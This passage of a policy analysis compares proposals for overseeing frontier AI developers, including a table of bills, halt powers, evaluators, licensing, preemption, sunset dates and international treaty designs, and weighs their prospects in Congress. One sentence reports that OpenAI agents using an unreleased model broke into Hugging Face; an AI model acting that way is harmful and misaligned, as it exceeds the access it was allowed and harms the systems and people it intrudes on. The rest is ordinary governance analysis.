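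Ackerman's two-month intervals would fit this calendar badly. After a first lapse date in May 2028, they would require votes by early July, early September and early November, so a developer would never wait more than two months for the next possible lapse. His intervals suit detention, where every extra week harms the person held, but a training run can take longer than two months.

The weakest assumption is the date the office opens. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed the House Science Committee in July 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, who co-authored the bills, called it "a frustratingly slow process". If Congress passed the law in the autumn of 2027 and gave the office twelve months from enactment, the mandate would expire in the middle of the 2028 campaign. The statute should therefore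 name a calendar date, and if the bill is more than a few months late, its sponsors should move that date to May 2029.

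## Comparing the current proposals

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had proposed more than half a dozen plans for controlling frontier AI. Most rely on the Commerce Department. Only one, a Senate bill from 2025, is known to set an end date for the oversight itself.

Three of the newer plans are similar: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act drafted by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with rival bills, a draft from Anthropic, a plan to charter AI companies, the voluntary White House Accord and a draft international agreement.

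| Proposal | Who decides | What it covers | Monitoring | Power to stop | Court review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Government tests, with code and weights on request | No release by a developer that refuses to take part | No special procedure | Seven years after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Secretary | Developers training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Licensed private verifiers, incident reports | Suspension of development if catastrophe is imminent | Unclear | None reported |
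| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocked releases, emergency halts, limits on pace | Sponsors promise due process | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Unclear | None reported |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department and National Security Agency | Models that Commerce defines | Review before release | Release usually depends on following the agency's advice | Unclear | Each review, after 60 days at most |
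| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Systems costing over $100 million in computing | Incident reports | Shutdown after an incident | Appeal within 60 days | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Unclear | Unclear | Court order | Before any halt | None reported |
| Charter proposal | Congress, or a new authority for smaller firms | Whole companies | Government tests, sworn reports | No operation without a charter | Unclear | Each charter, after ten years |
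| White House Accord | The companies | Signatories' models | Auditor hired by the company | None | None | None |
| MIRI draft agreement | International body | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chip registers and inspection | Outright ban | Left to each state | None, but states may withdraw |

The FRONTIER row combines the July bill with changes that Trahan announced on November 19, because she had not released a full revised text by the end of that month.

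### The Hawley-Blumenthal programme

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their US Senate bill in September 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and supply whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. The department would run classified tests in which skilled teams tried to defeat a model's safeguards, and would send the developer a report on the risks.

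Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, so the minimum is about 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on them each day.

The bill would give the government a great deal of information but very little control. A developer that took part in the programme and supplied its information could release a model that had done badly on the tests. The ban on release would apply only when a company gave outsiders access to a system, so it would not cover internal use. A developer would come under the programme as soon as it took steps to start a run, but the Secretary could not order the run to stop.

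The programme is better described as the trial stage of a permanent system than as a temporary mandate. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but within 360 days of enactment the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework, and then update the plan every year. The plan would recommend safety standards, licensing requirements, automatic monitoring of chips and cloud computing, and perhaps a new agency to run the framework. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

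A trial is a reasonable way to start when so little is known. But if the programme opened on day 90, the first plan would have to be based on at most nine months of tests. The department would also be judging its own trial, so the Government Accountability Office should write a separate assessment.

The sunset clause also has a drafting fault. It ends the programme, but the duty to take part and the ban on release are in another section, which has no end date. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from releasing a large model after seven years, because nobody could take part in a closed programme. A court would probably avoid that result, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt. The bill also authorises no money, so the programme would depend on annual spending bills from the start.

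### An end date for overriding the states

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, put its time limit on federal preemption. It would have overridden state rules on how developers build models, and the override would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Saxena notes that states would have kept their rules on how people use AI. Companies would have needed Congress to renew the override, and legislators could have asked for something in exchange.

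In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) thought the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but so sweeping in its treatment of the states that it would do more harm than good as written. The industry responds that developers need one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count is a fair sign of how much companies have to follow, though many such bills have nothing to do with training. Using its own assumptions, the group also estimates that a federal override would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

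The industry has been losing the argument that federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced a year later, would have barred states from adding obligations on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's November revision would set minimum federal rules and leave stricter state laws in force. None of the three Commerce Department bills would now override such laws.

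A federal floor suits a temporary overseer well because state laws, such as California's on frontier models, would still apply after the federal office closed. If Congress instead overrode state law permanently and then let its own overseer lapse, developers would have no safety regulator. Any override should therefore end on the same day as the federal oversight.

### Charters for companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would put the time limit on companies' permission to operate. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. All charters would need new approval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes many other conditions, including quarterly safety certifications by executives under penalty of perjury,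 a union representative and a safety specialist on each board, and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Jayapal released the plan in October as a framework, not a bill, and it does not define an AI company.

If Congress let a company's charter expire, the company would lose its right to do business, whereas an ordinary sunset takes a power away from the government. Charters would therefore give the government a lot of leverage over companies, but they would also make each renewal a political fight. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1791, then refused to renew the charter in 1811 by a single vote in each chamber. It voted to renew the second bank's charter in 1832, but President Jackson vetoed the bill, and the charter ran out in 1836. An AI company whose charter came up for renewal under a hostile president would be in the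 same position, and would have a strong reason to spend heavily on elections beforehand.

Jayapal models her licences on the federal oversight of national banks. Those banks' charters were also once limited, to 20 years, until Congress made them perpetual in the 1920s. The ten-year term of her licences is in any case too long to control the pace of training. A developer that did one or two frontier runs a year would train ten to twenty models between approvals. Only the separate rule requiring government approval before the release of high-risk systems would block the release of a dangerous one.

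### Private verifiers or government evaluators

The three Commerce Department bills differ most on who should examine the models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an under secretary for AI security would license private organisations to do it. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model, and the largest developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum penalty under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

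Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argues that legislators cannot write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results (Capitol Releases). He is right that rules become outdated quickly. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would have to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, which requires enough technical staff to identify them.

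The industry has its own objection to outside audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the bipartisan framework's auditing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Government evaluators would keep those secrets in fewer hands, and they can hold security clearances, which Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testers lack.

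The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. METR has a similar position at Anthropic by invitation, whereas the Act would give its evaluators a right to be there. Models would have to meet government standards. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier would largely check whether a company had followed its own plan.

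In September, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), called such standards a minimum requirement and argued that voluntary access reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Nobody yet knows how to write a standard that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones, which is the best reason for the Act's caution. But the government can already set standards for some simpler things, such as how a company isolates its test environments, and those would have been useful in July.

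### Limits on the pace of development

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. "Development" should cover training runs, while the AI Kill Switch Act leaves it unclear whether they are covered. Showing that a risk is "imminent" would be harder, because nobody has used the model halfway through a run and the developer could argue that any catastrophe was still months away.

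The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing and other inputs that go into the models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

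A limit on inputs would slow only part of the growth in capabilities. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to double the computing in its largest run each year, while training methods became three times as efficient each year. After two years, the largest run would use 4 times as much computing, but matching it with the original methods would take 36 times as much. A limit on capabilities would account for better methods, but CAISI would need a measure that developers could not manipulate, and it would often learn that a model had exceeded the limit only after much of the training was over.

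The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then the Secretary could stop a run but would have no evaluators inside the companies to say which run to stop. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, the month after the next presidential election. If the mandate lasted only two years, the delay would leave just six months of full oversight. The reporting duties, at least, should begin on the same day as the power to halt.

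Rep. Sara Jacobs promises due process and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The protection due process gives depends on how long a halt can last without a judge's approval.

### Approval before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies would at least know the rules, which they do not under the administration's secret framework. The drawback is the delay that any licensing system brings.

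Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, address delay differently in their American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed the deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The reviews would be compulsory, unlike those under Trump's June executive order. The deadline protects companies from a stalling agency, but a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers were short of staff. A better rule would require the government to go to court if it needed more than 60 days.

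Approval at release comes too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were using an unreleased model. Schiff seems aware of this, since he called in September for independent monitors inside every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. In June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's own models offline within hours by sending a letter, so the company has an interest in giving the power to halt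 models to the courts instead.

There is still a good argument for requiring a judge's approval first. The president cannot dismiss a federal judge, and this administration had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military use. Federal judges can also act within a day if necessary. But before stopping a training run, the government would have to persuade someone with no technical training, using evidence that the developer understands far better. A 14-day order that lapses without a judge's approval would keep most of the protection and still let the government act first.

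Amodei's position changed within six weeks. His November outline would let regulators block unsafe models and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams. The outline is closer to the bills in Congress than to his company's draft.

### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September did not rule out later regulation, CityNews reports, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. He called the agreement "morally binding". Schiff replied that there was "too much of a collective action problem", because a careful company falls behind its rivals (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

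The accord's main advantage is speed, since its first deadlines fall in December 2026 and January 2027, before the new Congress could pass any of these bills. A broken promise might also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But nobody could use the accord to stop a run, and a company could leave at any time, so the accord may end sooner than a temporary law would, even though it has no end date. It would be most useful as a rehearsal for permanent rules, if the auditors' reports reached Congress before it settled on them.

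### International designs

None of the American bills would bind a developer in China. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, far too quickly for an inspector to intervene. A hidden cluster of 16 would take about five years. The agreement therefore depends on finding chips before anyone uses them for a forbidden run.

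The draft has no end date, because it is meant to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. A state could withdraw after a year's notice, but would have to spend that year helping inspectors confirm that it could not train forbidden systems afterwards. A government that could accept this condition would have little reason to leave. One that wanted to resume training would probably refuse to cooperate, and the other members would have to decide how far to go to stop it.

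MIRI argues that any weaker arrangement leaves countries racing each other towards a system nobody can control. Critics doubt that the United States and China would accept such intrusive checks, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not exist yet. The limit would also forbid runs far smaller than those behind today's ordinary commercial models, so justifying it would require much stronger evidence of danger than justifying a two-year American overseer.

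Other proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that a similar body should inspect AI projects above some level of capability or computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency certify national regulators, and that countries without a certified regulator be denied advanced chips. The chip restriction is important because inspection alone can't stop a violation. When the IAEA finds one, its board can only report it to the United Nations, where the Security Council may or may not act.

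The nuclear treaties also show the risk of letting states leave. A state withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI agreement would lose its supply of new chips, but could start training at once on the chips it already had. An AI agreement should therefore require a long notice period and keep inspectors in place until that period ends.

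Treaties can have sunset clauses too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members had to extend it either for a further fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026 with no successor, although both countries still had thousands of warheads. An end date is riskier in a treaty than in a national law, because one unwilling government can prevent a renewal.

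### Prospects in the new Congress

All the pending American bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chairman in November, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, according to Broadband Breakfast. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the same weeks to push through a bill of their own (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Neither bill had passed by early December. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the FRONTIER Act in July for going from draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks, but passing a bill is harder than introducing one.

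Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On those figures, if they vote together, they need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and 31 more votes in the House. A few Republicans, including Maloy, Lawler and Hawley, have backed AI safety bills, but far fewer than an override would require.

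Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, however, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the figure may overstate the mandate for regulating AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

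The White House wants one light-touch national standard in place of state laws, so the obvious bargain would be to override state laws in exchange for a power to stop dangerous training runs. Democrats have moved away from this bargain just as they have won enough seats to negotiate. A temporary override, like the three-year one in the June draft, might bring the two sides closer. Democrats could also attach the power to stop runs to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

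Congress would have to settle its own divisions first. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. Under any plan for a single overseer, one of these committees loses influence to the other.

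Even if signed into law, the SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would leave the decision to halt a training run with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom Trump can fire and whose conduct House Democrats are investigating. He could decline to use the power, or use it against a company that had annoyed the president. Democrats might accept this to have the law in place when the next president takes office in January 2029. But they would need court review and published reasons from the first day, rather than after 18 months.
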